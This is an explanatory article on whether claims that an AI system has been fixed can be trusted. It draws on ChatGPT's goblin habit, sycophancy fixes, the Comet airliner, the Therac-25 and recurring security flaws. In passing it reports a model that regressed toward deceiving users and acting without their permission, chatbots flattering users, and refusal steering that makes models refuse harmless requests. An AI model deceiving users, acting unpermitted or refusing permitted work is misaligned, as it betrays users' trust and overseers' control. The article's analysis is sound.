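# Whether claims that a deployed AI system has been fixed can be trusted

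## What it means to say that a failure has been fixed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and driverless cars keep making mistakes after their makers release them. When a mistake attracts attention, the maker usually changes something and soon announces that it has fixed the problem. A fix here means any change intended to stop a failure from happening again, whether or not it works. People outside the company can seldom examine the change itself, so they have to judge it from the announcement, perhaps a test result, and what the system does next.

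In an example from April 2026, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had begun to put goblins and gremlins into its metaphors, and the problem grew over several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. OpenAI had encouraged this personality in training with an automatic score, which was higher for answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI retired the personality, dropped the score and filtered creature words out of its training data. The press treated this as a fix, as in Shrivastava's article *OpenAI fixes ChatGPT bug that made it overuse goblin and gremlin metaphors*.

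OpenAI had started training its next model, GPT-5.5, before it found out why its models kept mentioning goblins, and GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than the model before it. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool. MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI tells ChatGPT models to stop talking about goblins* quotes it: "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless the user's question clearly calls for them. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who like the goblins. Whether adding the instruction counts as fixing the habit depends on what "fixed" means.

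### Five meanings of "fixed"

In an invented case, a railway company refunds half the fare when a train runs more than thirty minutes late, and all of it after an hour. A passenger writes to the company's chatbot, "My train was 40 minutes late, so I get a full refund, right?" The chatbot says yes. A newspaper prints the exchange, and the company announces a fix.

In its weakest sense, "fixed" means only that the reported case no longer occurs. The company can do that in an afternoon by storing a correct answer to that one question, but the system may still say yes to another passenger who types "forty minutes late again, you owe me the whole fare".

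A larger claim is that the whole failure mode no longer occurs. A failure mode is a kind of failure, in this case promising money that the rules do not allow. Fixing a single case can leave so much of the failure mode in place that researchers have built a test for the difference. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collects 400 cases in which openly available language models gave real help with a harmful request. For each case, its method generates 19 rewordings with the same harmful aim (paraphrases, translations, misspellings) and 10 harmless prompts that share the original's structure or vocabulary. A repair that blocks the original prompt but not the rewordings has fixed little more than that single case.

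Suppose the railway company does better and installs a filter that catches every reply promising too large a refund. The chatbot made those promises because its training had rewarded replies that passengers liked, so it tends to tell them what they hope to hear. The filter stops the bad refund promises but doesn't change this tendency. A week later, the chatbot assures someone that they can take a full-size bicycle on a rush-hour train, which isn't allowed. The failure mode is gone, but the fault, meaning the defect inside the system, remains.

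The company retrains the chatbot until the leaning disappears. A passenger whose train was 70 minutes late then asks for the full refund the rules entitle her to, and the chatbot offers half. The retraining removed the original fault, but the claim that it broke nothing else is false.

Something like this may have happened to ChatGPT in October 2026. OpenAI updated the free version's model to shorten its answers and reduce "excessively flattering language", according to release notes quoted in Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own safety document, the new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of the company's measures. Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on a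 harder set from 27.2 to 22.8. Because OpenAI changed length and tone in the same update, these figures can't show which change caused the decline.

A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence that changing one trait can harm another. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to answer more warmly. The chance of a wrong answer on factual and medical questions rose by about 7 percentage points on average. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for one small model, so a company that checked only those tests would have missed the harm. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, accuracy mostly held or improved. In the ChatGPT update, by contrast, less flattery came with more errors. Probably no general rule predicts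 which changes of manner reduce accuracy, so a company has to test each change.

Finally, "fixed" can mean that the failure rate is below a stated level. Suppose the railway's retraining removed the leaning and broke nothing, but the chatbot also looks up refund rules in a table that is out of date for two routes. It still makes wrong promises in one conversation in 200, when the company had pledged one in 1,000. The company had found only one of the two faults causing the wrong promises.

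AI companies often announce improvements as rates. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI credits an update with cutting unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. Search Engine Journal reports another OpenAI figure, a 71% fall over two months in the share of health answers flagged for a possible factual problem. A percentage fall means little without the starting rate, and showing that a failure is rare requires observing a great deal of use. The figures also depend on which conversations the company counted. In an August 2026 update on the safety of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI warns that error rates on one of its main test sets do not represent ordinary traffic, because it built the set from hard cases that its existing models were handling badly.

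A broader claim among these five can be true while a narrower one is false. For example, the railway could bring its rate of wrong promises under one in 1,000 while its system still answered the first passenger's exact question wrongly every time.

### Faults, failures and triggers

Engineers settled most of the vocabulary for describing failures long before chatbots. The standard source is a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. The failure is what a user sees. It results from an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. The fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of that error, since someone has to diagnose it and the diagnosis may be mistaken.

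A fault can lie dormant for years until the right input, its trigger, activates it (the paper calls this the activation pattern). For the railway chatbot, the trigger is a question that reveals what the passenger wants to hear. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most faults left in large software are elusive, meaning that engineers struggle to reproduce them because their triggers are rare combinations of inputs and internal conditions. If a company cannot reproduce a failure, the fault may be gone, or the company may not have found the trigger.

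Removal eliminates the fault, so no trigger can bring the failure back. Suppression leaves the fault in place and stops it from showing under some conditions. The difference is easiest to see in ordinary software, where one can point to the fault. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) compares the official repair of a security flaw in joblib, a Python library, with one written by an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The library ran text that a user could control as program code, so an attacker could put harmful commands in it. The official repair accepts only simple arithmetic on one named quantity. Gemini's version checks the text for suspicious patterns and then runs it as before. Both would stop the obvious attacks, but an attacker who found harmful text that the patterns missed would still get through Gemini's version.

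Such an attack would be a variant, a new failure that reaches the same fault, or a near copy of it, by another route. The railway chatbot's promise about the bicycle is also a variant. A regression occurs when a later change brings back a fixed failure or causes a new one. The passenger who was offered half her refund encountered a regression. Whole models can also regress. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped a planned release because the model had become worse about deceiving users and acting without their permission, although it was less lazy. Because of regressions, Avižienis and colleagues want engineers to repeat their checks after every correction.

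Suppression is still a legitimate way to deal with a failure. The 2004 paper treats "fault tolerance", which means avoiding failures while faults are present, as a proper branch of engineering, and it describes repairs that start with a workaround and remove the fault later. But according to the paper, engineers must know the coverage of such a measure, which is roughly the share of faults or errors it handles. A company that announces a suppression as a removal hides the need to ask about coverage.

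### Why a language model has no faulty line

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. A program builds a reply by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the function again. The function's output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Most models have billions of them, and nobody sets them by hand.

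A model's weights start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens the model continues text very well, but it may answer a question with more questions, because questions in text are often followed by more questions.

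Developers then fine-tune the model, which means running much the same procedure on a smaller, sometimes tiny, set of example conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues changed their models' manner with 1,617 conversations.

In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model produces replies, people or another program score them, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The goblin habit began at this stage. OpenAI's audit of its training found that in 76.2% of the datasets, the score for the Nerdy personality favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI had applied that score only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate when it was off. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning, and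 OpenAI found many goblins among the examples for GPT-5.5, so later training could reinforce a habit learned earlier.

A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can often correct the line of code that causes it. A language model's behaviour comes from weights set during training, and a habit such as agreeing with customers depends on many weights that also affect other behaviour. Researchers have had some success in finding directions in a model's internal activity associated with a behaviour, but Canesse and colleagues note that strengthening the direction for refusal can make a model refuse harmless requests as well.

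The goblins did have something close to a faulty line, the Nerdy score, but it was part of the training process. Deleting it changed what later models would learn but did not change GPT-5.5's weights.

### Where a fix can go

The quickest remedy is often a rollback, in which the company replaces the faulty version with an earlier one. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users. A rollback rids the running system of faults that the withdrawn version introduced. Older faults remain, and the training method that produced the faulty version may produce the same faults again.

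Standing instructions are text that the company puts before every conversation, such as the instruction about goblins in Codex. They don't change the model's weights, so they can only suppress a failure. They also tend to affect behavior less than training does. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed two models to be warm, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than when they trained the models to be warm.

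An output filter is a separate program that inspects each reply and blocks the bad ones. It too can only suppress a failure, and testing the filtered product reveals little about the model behind it. For that reason, OpenAI runs some of its safety tests with such outer safeguards switched off. A company can also intervene before the text reaches the model. *GlitchPatch* (2026) deals with "glitch tokens", odd fragments of text that make models misbehave, by splitting the input into different tokens. Across ten models it repaired 85% of the glitches and broke nothing that had worked, because inputs without a glitch token pass through unaltered. This is still suppression, since the models' weights never change, but it seems a good solution for such a narrow fault.

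Some methods push the model's internal activity towards refusal while it runs, which also leaves the weights unchanged. Canesse and colleagues tested four of these methods and found that the model could begin refusing many harmless prompts that resembled the repaired one, even while its scores on a general knowledge exam stayed nearly level.

Further training changes a model's weights, so it can remove a fault. It can also just teach the model not to show the fault in the situations that came up in training, and the two results may look the same from outside. Direct edits to a model carry the same risk. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an edit meant to stop a model from reciting a passage it had memorised. When the program running the model always picked the most likely next token, the edited model stopped at once. When the program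 instead tracked five candidate continuations and chose among them, the model recited the passage word for word. This one selected example doesn't show how often such edits fail, but it does show that running a model in the usual way can fail to reveal what is still in it.

Some fixes fall between retraining a model and giving it new instructions. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) compares toxic replies from four versions of a model: the original, a retrained one, the original with the fixed instruction "Generate safe responses", and the original with a small trained add-on. Although the add-on is trained, removing it restores the original model, including its fault.

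Changing the training data or the scoring is the closest equivalent to correcting a faulty line in a program's source file. If developers remove whatever taught the model the fault and retrain from scratch, the new model may never learn it. This is slow and expensive, doesn't fix models already in use, and depends on a correct diagnosis. Filtering data by word is also imprecise. OpenAI's search for goblins turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but any creature that nobody thought to look for would have stayed in the data.

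Finally, a company can limit what people may use the system for. Google withdrew its AI-written search summaries for certain medical queries after *The Guardian* reported inaccurate guidance in them, according to Search Engine Journal. Such a limit suppresses the failure by keeping the trigger away from the fault, so it works only as well as the company can recognise the trigger. Retiring the Nerdy personality was partly such a limit. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 once users could no longer select that personality, but they returned in GPT-5.5, which never offered it.

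## The Comet airliner and the Therac-25: repairs aimed at the wrong cause

OpenAI eventually traced its goblins to one score used in training, but engineers often have to decide whether a machine is safe to use again before they know why it failed. They faced that decision in 1954 with the Comet, the first jet airliner, and in 1985 with the Therac-25, a machine that treats cancer with radiation. In both cases engineers changed the parts they suspected, the machine went back into use, and more people died. Later repairs to both machines worked.

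### Modifications for every imaginable cause

The British company de Havilland built the Comet, and British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) began flying passengers in it in May 1952. The Comet cruised at 35,000 feet or more, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. Because the air at that height is too thin to breathe, the cabin was kept at a higher pressure than the air outside. The difference reached 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than in other aircraft. On every flight, the cabin's metal skin stretched as this difference grew and relaxed as it shrank.

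On 10 January 1954 a Comet left Rome for London. Twenty minutes later, at about 27,000 feet, a radio message from its crew stopped in mid-sentence. The aircraft fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC suspended its Comet passenger services at once. A committee of engineers from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which assessed aircraft designs for the British government, met to decide what had to change before the Comet could fly passengers again.

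The Navy was still searching the seabed, so the committee had little wreckage to go on. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), it drew up a list of possible causes:

- dangerous vibration of the control surfaces
- structural failure, for example in a violent gust
- a malfunction of the flying controls
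- metal fatigue, mainly in the wings
- a sudden loss of cabin pressure
- an engine fire

Engineers then inspected and modified the aircraft with all of these in mind. They fitted steel plates around parts of the engines in case a turbine blade broke off, although no blade had ever failed in that type of engine. When the committee finished, it still thought fire was the most likely cause.

Metal fatigue is cracking under a repeated load, even one much smaller than the steady load the metal could carry. The committee considered it more likely in the wings than in the cabin, because gusts load a wing far more often than flights pressurise a cabin. A 1953 test was also reassuring, because De Havilland had pressurised the front section of a cabin about 18,000 times before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, and the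 one lost near Elba had made only 1,290.

Nobody claimed to have found the cause. Lord Brabazon, chairman of the Air Registration Board, told the minister responsible that there was no definite explanation, but that the modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The Air Safety Board, a separate advisory body, also recommended returning to normal service. Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March.

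On 8 April a Comet flying from Rome to Cairo broke up near Naples, close to the top of its climb, and all 21 people on board died. After the Elba accident, engineers had given this aircraft special checks, modified its structure, controls and fire protection, and tested its cabin at 11 pounds per square inch, a third above the working pressure.

Brabazon admitted in his letter that the cause had not been found, but the case for flying again was sound only if the true cause was on the committee's list and the matching modification would fix it. Nobody had tested either assumption. The committee had come close, because its list included a sudden loss of cabin pressure, but it worried mainly about defects in the window panels and saw no reason to suspect the cabin's structure.

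### The water tank at Farnborough

After the second accident, the government withdrew the Comet's permission to fly and gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research centre at Farnborough. Both aircraft had broken up at a similar stage of flight. The modifications made after the first accident had not prevented the second, which seemed to rule out many possible causes. On 18 April the centre's director, Sir Arnold Hall, decided to test a whole cabin for fatigue, as one of several lines of inquiry.

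His engineers took a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights and put its cabin in a tank of water. They filled the cabin with water too, then repeatedly pumped in more to raise the pressure and let it out again. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a break would release little energy. With air, a burst cabin would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and probably destroyed the evidence of where the break began. Each cycle of pressure represented one flight, and machinery bent the wings to imitate gusts. About every 1,000 cycles, the engineers raised the pressure to 11 pounds per square inch.

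After 1,830 cycles in the tank, which brought its total to 3,060 flights, the cabin failed from fatigue, splitting open from the corner of a window. Algae in the water had discoloured part of the crack, so that part must have been open for several cycles before the final break. The cabin failed during one of the tests at higher pressure, but the court of inquiry accepted that a few more ordinary cycles would have had much the same result.

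The engineers repaired the cabin and attached strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, near the window corners. They concluded that the stress at the very edge was probably over 40,000 pounds per square inch at normal cabin pressure. The metal breaks at about 65,000. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin. The court's technical advisers pointed out that both figures could be right, but a fatigue crack starts where the stress is highest.

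The tank test showed that a Comet cabin could fail in this way, but not that the one near Elba had. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, doubted that it had. He thought it improbable that two other aircraft would both fail after about 1,000 flights if 3,060 was a typical life. The investigators answered that fatigue lives vary a great deal. Among nominally identical structures under high stress, one may last nine times as long as another, and the longest-lived of these three Comets had lasted only about three times as long as the shortest-lived. The tank test also left out some sources of fatigue, such as engine vibration, so its 3,060 flights might have meant about 2,500 in service. Tye accepted that he couldn't name a cause the investigators had failed to consider.

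The wreckage provided better evidence. Farnborough's engineers broke up wooden models in the air to study how the pieces fell, and later asked for a search further back along the flight path. An Italian fishing boat there brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two small windows for radio aerials. Experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near the corner of one window. Scratches and paint on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had hit them before the wings broke off, so the cabin had burst first. The investigators could now produce a failure in a tank, and they had found signs of the same kind of failure on the crashed aircraft.

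They had no such evidence for the second accident. According to Hansard (1955), the minister told Parliament that the court could not say for certain what caused it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's review, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, adds that the investigators found nothing inconsistent with the same cause.

### Why the 1953 test was wrong

De Havilland's test had suggested a life several times longer than the one found in the tank, mostly because of what the company had done to the test section beforehand.

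| Cabin | Highest pressure in strength tests (pounds per square inch) | Pressurisations before failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De Havilland's front section | 16.5 | about 18,000 |
| Aircraft in the Farnborough tank | 11 | 3,060 |
| Aircraft lost near Elba | 11 | 1,290 |
| Aircraft lost near Naples | 11 | 900 |

De Havilland had tested the cabin's strength by raising the pressure in its front section to twice the working level, which permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. When the company later applied ordinary pressure to the same section, the stress at the corners was lower than in a new cabin. The FAA explains that the strength test had accidentally made the section more resistant to fatigue. None of the Comets that carried passengers had been pressurized to twice the working level.

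The court called the stretching at least a partial explanation. Its advisers noted another difference, that the test section ended in a stiff wall close to the windows, which may have changed the stress around them. De Havilland's chief structural engineer had known that the earlier strength tests might lengthen the section's life. He thought 18,000 cycles left a large enough margin that this didn't matter, and the court found his view reasonable given what engineers knew at the time.

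De Havilland's redesign used thicker metal in the cabin and stronger, reshaped windows to lower the stress around every opening. The court never established exactly where the first crack had begun, though it thought the bolt hole more likely than a small manufacturing crack at the opposite corner of the same window. This uncertainty hardly mattered for the redesign because, as a metallurgist told the inquiry, a structure can tolerate the small flaws that manufacturing always leaves if the general stress is low. If the stress is high, he said, the maker has to guard against even the tiniest flaws.

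The rules for testing changed too. The Air Registration Board decided to require two complete airframes of certain new designs, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. From 1956, British rules required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that nobody had already used for strength tests. The Comet returned to airline service after four years as the Comet 4. The FAA counts three structural break-ups of Comets, and the one near Naples was the last. (The first happened in 1953 in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, and the official finding still blames the storm.)

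### The Therac-25 and the switch theory

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with either electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a narrow beam until it was weak enough to be safe. For X-rays, the machine fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, and a thick filter absorbed much of the resulting radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. Its third position held a mirror and an ordinary light for aiming, and the beam was supposed to stay off there. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge overdose.

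The maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had given its previous model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off in a dangerous state, whatever the computer did. In the Therac-25, it left many of these checks to software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and government files to reconstruct what followed. *Therac-25 software development and design* describes the program. One person wrote it over several years, and AECL seems to have done very little testing of the software separately from the machine. A manager told users that the company had tested it for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant "2,700 hours of use".

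AECL installed eleven Therac-25 machines, and six patients are known to have received massive overdoses. The first overdose was in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. When the hospital's physicist asked whether the beam could come on without the magnets spreading it, AECL's engineers said it could not.

The second accident happened in Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July 1985. The machine stopped after five seconds and its display showed that it had given no dose. Therac-25s often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the "proceed" key, as operators normally did. The same thing happened several more times before the machine shut down completely. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day without trouble. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. She died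 of her cancer in November. If she had lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation.

AECL could not reproduce the failure. Its engineers suspected one of the three switches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer. To study this, they wired false switch signals into a machine and found real weaknesses. One wrong signal could leave the computer unable to determine the turntable's position, and a locking pin could engage when the turntable was far out of place. AECL changed the design so that the computer could still identify the position if one switch failed, and added a software check on the turntable's movement.

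These were sensible improvements, but the experiment showed only what would happen if a switch failed. It gave no evidence that one had failed in Hamilton, and tests of the switch were inconclusive. AECL told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that it could "only suspect" the cause. Yet AECL told hospitals that the new design was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", which means at least 100,000 times.

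### Where the factor of 100,000 came from

Leveson and Turner could find no good basis for this figure. They suggest that AECL may have combined the small chance of a switch failing with the chances of other safeguards failing. If a switch fails once in 100,000 operations, and an accident now also requires some unrelated failure, multiplying the two probabilities makes the accident 100,000 times rarer. That calculation would be correct for accidents that begin with a switch, but it leaves out those that begin in the software.

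Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bad switch causes 1 overdose in every 100,000 treatments and an undiscovered software fault causes 10. If the company makes the switch problem 100,000 times rarer, it prevents almost all the overdoses caused by the switch, but the 10 caused by the software remain. The patient's risk falls by about 9%, from 11 overdoses per 100,000 treatments to about 10.

AECL had already excluded programming errors from its safety analysis of March 1983, arguing that extensive testing had reduced them. In the same analysis, it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for the number.

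The unsupported claim of a fix soon helped to hide another failure. AECL modified the machine at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in September 1985. In December a patient there developed a striped red mark on her hip after treatment. The staff looked for explanations, and even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They also asked AECL, which replied in February 1986 that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed in an overdose because of the new safety devices and the promised improvement of five orders of magnitude. The staff recorded the cause as unknown.

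A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic, however, recommended in September 1985 that the machine have a device independent of the computer to check the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986, reporting four more incidents with the turntable. AECL did not install one.

### Eight seconds in Tyler

On 21 March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, returned to the bottom of the screen and started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The display showed a dose much lower than prescribed, so she pressed "proceed". But the patient had already received a massive overdose. He was getting off the table to find help when the beam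 came on again, and he died five months later.

Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. They suggested that the patient had suffered an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the centre put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received an overdose and died within three weeks.

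This time the centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to retrace what she had done. After many attempts, they found that the failure depended on how fast she edited the prescription. Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to cause it at will. When an AECL engineer said that he could not reproduce the failure, Hager explained that the edits had to be typed faster. AECL then got a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

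Once they could repeat the failure, AECL's engineers could find the fault. After the operator entered a treatment type, the program took about eight seconds to set certain magnets. It was supposed to check for corrections throughout that time, but it did so only while a stored marker was switched on. A timing routine that ran several times during those eight seconds switched the marker off at the end of its first run. If the operator made a correction after that and finished before the eight seconds were up, the part of the program that set the magnets did not register it, but the part that positioned the turntable did. The machine therefore fired with its beam set for X-rays and the turntable set for electrons, while the screen showed the corrected prescription.

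AECL may have encountered a related fault earlier. Its quality control manager testified that the company had found a problem with the "cursor up" key in the machine's service mode in early 1985 and again that summer. Both times, AECL thought it had fixed the problem. Leveson and Turner could not establish whether it was related to the deaths in Tyler.

On 15 April 1986 AECL wrote to all its users, telling them, as a temporary measure, to stop using the "cursor up" key, remove its cap and fix its contacts open with electrical tape. An operator who made a mistake would have to re-enter the whole prescription. This only suppressed the fault, but it was reasonable in an emergency because AECL now knew the trigger. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger, so hospitals could not judge how much depended on the tape. The FDA declared the machine defective and demanded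 a plan for correcting it.

The older Therac-20 contained the same programming error. At a teaching centre in Chicago, fuses and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students started using the machine. The centre's physicist traced the trips to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions. The error killed patients in Texas, but it was only a nuisance in Chicago because the Therac-20 had separate circuits that kept the beam off.

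### A second fault in Yakima

AECL and the FDA spent the rest of 1986 arguing over the correction plan. By December the FDA had agreed that the software changes appeared to correct the specific faults behind the accidents in Tyler. On 17 January 1987, before AECL had installed the changes, another patient in Yakima received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and he died in April.

The operator had been using the mirror position to line up the beam, and had then given the "set" command to move the turntable back for treatment. The program should have checked the turntable's position before firing, but it made this check only if a stored number was not zero. While the machine prepared for a treatment, the program repeated a setup routine several hundred times, adding one to this number each time. The number was stored in a single byte, which can't hold a value above 255, so on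 every 256th repetition it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the command at one of these moments, and the beam came on with the mirror in its path.

Taping over the key could not have prevented this overdose, because nobody had edited a prescription. AECL planned a simple repair for this fault, in which the program would store a fixed nonzero number instead of counting. But two unrelated faults had now produced overdoses, and the FDA knew of at least two more features of the software that might expose patients to unnecessary radiation. An FDA director wrote in an internal memo that the planned changes could reasonably be expected to correct the faults found in Tyler, but that they did not justify the same confidence in the whole system.

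The new accident led Edward Miller of the FDA to think that the same thing had probably happened in Hamilton, and that the changes to the switches had not really solved the problem. Leveson and Turner agree that software was the more likely cause, but nobody can now prove which fault was responsible.

### Protection that did not depend on the diagnosis

In February 1987 the FDA and the Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The restriction lasted until August. AECL's final plan, in July, corrected the known software faults and made more than twenty other changes to the program. It also added hardware:

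- a circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse of dangerous strength
- a sensor that showed operators the turntable's exact position, as the Hamilton consultant had recommended almost two years earlier
- an interlock to ensure that the target and filter were in place for X-ray treatment

The old system cut off the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The patient in the first Tyler accident may have received the entire overdose in less than a second.

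The FDA also examined the evidence for the repairs, and one reviewer noticed that AECL's own test results seemed to show the correction for the Tyler fault did not work. AECL answered that a technician had filled in the form wrongly, and promised to repeat the test. An outside consultant inspected the most dangerous parts of the program. He found no way for the code that controlled the spreading magnets and the beam's energy to produce a wrong result, but the code was so complicated that he could not be confident in it. AECL therefore added interlocks for both functions, which worked independently of the computer.

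Leveson and Turner, writing in 1993, knew of no overdoses after January 1987. Because there were only eleven machines, that record alone is weak evidence that the repair worked. A better reason to think so is that the repair did not depend on AECL having found every fault.

Engineers who can reproduce a failure can test a fix by making the change and trying to cause the failure again. If they can't reproduce it, normal operation after a repair is very weak evidence that the repair worked, since the unrepaired Therac-25 in Hamilton also ran normally for six more patients on the day of the accident. A company that can't reproduce a failure can still say that it has improved the product, but it has no good grounds for saying that it has fixed the failure. For the Comet, investigators reproduced the failure in the tank, the wreckage confirmed that the same failure had happened in flight, and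 the redesign lowered the stress that had caused it.

Reproducing the Therac-25's failure showed AECL the fault behind the Tyler accidents but gave no hint of the one in Yakima, which investigators never reproduced and found by reading the program. The cause in Hamilton remained uncertain. The new circuit dealt with all of these cases because it responded to the strength of the beam, whichever fault had produced it. The Comet modifications of early 1954 were also meant to work whatever the cause, but each one blocked a particular cause that somebody had thought of. Steel plates around an engine, for example, could not protect against a split in the cabin. The nearest equivalent to the Therac-25 circuit for an aircraft is what the FAA calls "fail-safe" design, which Boeing used for its 707. If one part cracks, other parts carry the load and the structure stops the crack from spreading.

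Independent protection is a form of suppression, and it has limits. A circuit that reacts to an excessive pulse does not protect patients from receiving too little radiation, which users had also complained about. As AECL first described it, the circuit took its signal from the machine's existing radiation sensors, so it was independent of the software but not of those sensors. The design also needed checking. In one version of the plan, AECL confused "high" and "low" signals in its description of the turntable interlock, and the FDA caught the mistake.

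Miller wrote in 1987 that the FDA could not be certain that all the dangerous software problems had been found. But he was confident that the added hardware and software protection would prevent catastrophic consequences when the remaining ones appeared.

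## Security patches: flaws that came back after being fixed

Operators set off the Therac-25's faults by accident. Software companies also have to repair faults that people search for on purpose. A vulnerability is a fault that lets an attacker make a program do things its owner would not allow, such as handing over private files. A patch is a change to the program that repairs the vulnerability.

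Whoever reports a vulnerability usually supplies a "proof of concept", an input that triggers it. Companies therefore seldom face AECL's problem of a failure they can't reproduce, and they can run the proof of concept again after patching. If it no longer works, the patch blocks that input, but an attacker may still be able to reach the fault in another way.

### Google's counts of exploited flaws

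Companies learn of some vulnerabilities, called "zero-days", only after attackers have begun to use them, which leaves no time to prepare a patch. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, reviewed the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 and found that six were closely related to flaws that were already public (Stone, 2021, *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*). In some cases the attackers needed to change only a line or two of code.

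The share was higher in 2022. Stone (2022) counted 18 zero-days up to the middle of June, and at least nine were variants of flaws that companies had already patched. Four of those nine were variants of zero-days from 2021, so attackers came back after only about a year. For all of 2022, Stone (2023), in *The ups and downs of 0-days*, reports 17 variants among 41 zero-days.

Deciding what counts as a variant takes some judgement. One of the nine from early 2022 was a flaw in Google's Pixel phone that repeated a known mistake in a different part of Linux, the operating system underneath Android, so the patch for the earlier flaw may have worked perfectly where the developers applied it. Stone doubted that attackers had exploited one of the six from 2020, a flaw in the Firefox browser, because nobody had found a way to trigger it without shutting the program down.

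The totals also change as people discover old attacks. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. It also puts the total for each of the last five years between 60 and 100, so Google's figure for 2022 must have grown well beyond Stone's count of 41. These totals don't show how many zero-days were variants. The 41% share of variants describes the zero-days Google knew about in mid-2023, and the share among those it knows about now could be higher or lower.

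### Blocked paths and lost repairs

Stone calls a patch correct if it leaves no way to exploit the vulnerability, and comprehensive if it covers every place in the program that needs the same repair. She considers a patch complete only if it is both.

In 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in win32k, a component of Windows. Microsoft blocked the path through the program that the demonstration exploit had taken but left the underlying fault, and in 2022 attackers triggered it by a different path. Similarly, a 2020 zero-day in the part of Windows that handles printing for older programs differed from a 2019 one mainly in the type of message the attacker sent to that component. Even after Microsoft patched the 2020 flaw, attackers could still have exploited it.

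Apple made a simpler mistake in a component of the iPhone's software. A program could supply a size that was too large, so Apple added a check for sizes that were too large but not for sizes that were too small. Attackers exploited a variant of the flaw in 2022.

The longest series in these reviews involves an old component of Internet Explorer that ran scripts in web pages. In certain situations, it lost track of data that a script was still using. Google attributes four zero-days of this kind, over about two years, to a single attacker who used the same method each time. Microsoft had been fixing these situations one at a time, so the attacker only had to find another. Microsoft patched the second zero-day in September 2019, but the original demonstration still worked on patched computers. A second patch in November fixed this and also covered a variant. In January 2020 another variant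 appeared, in which the component lost track of the data in a slightly different situation.

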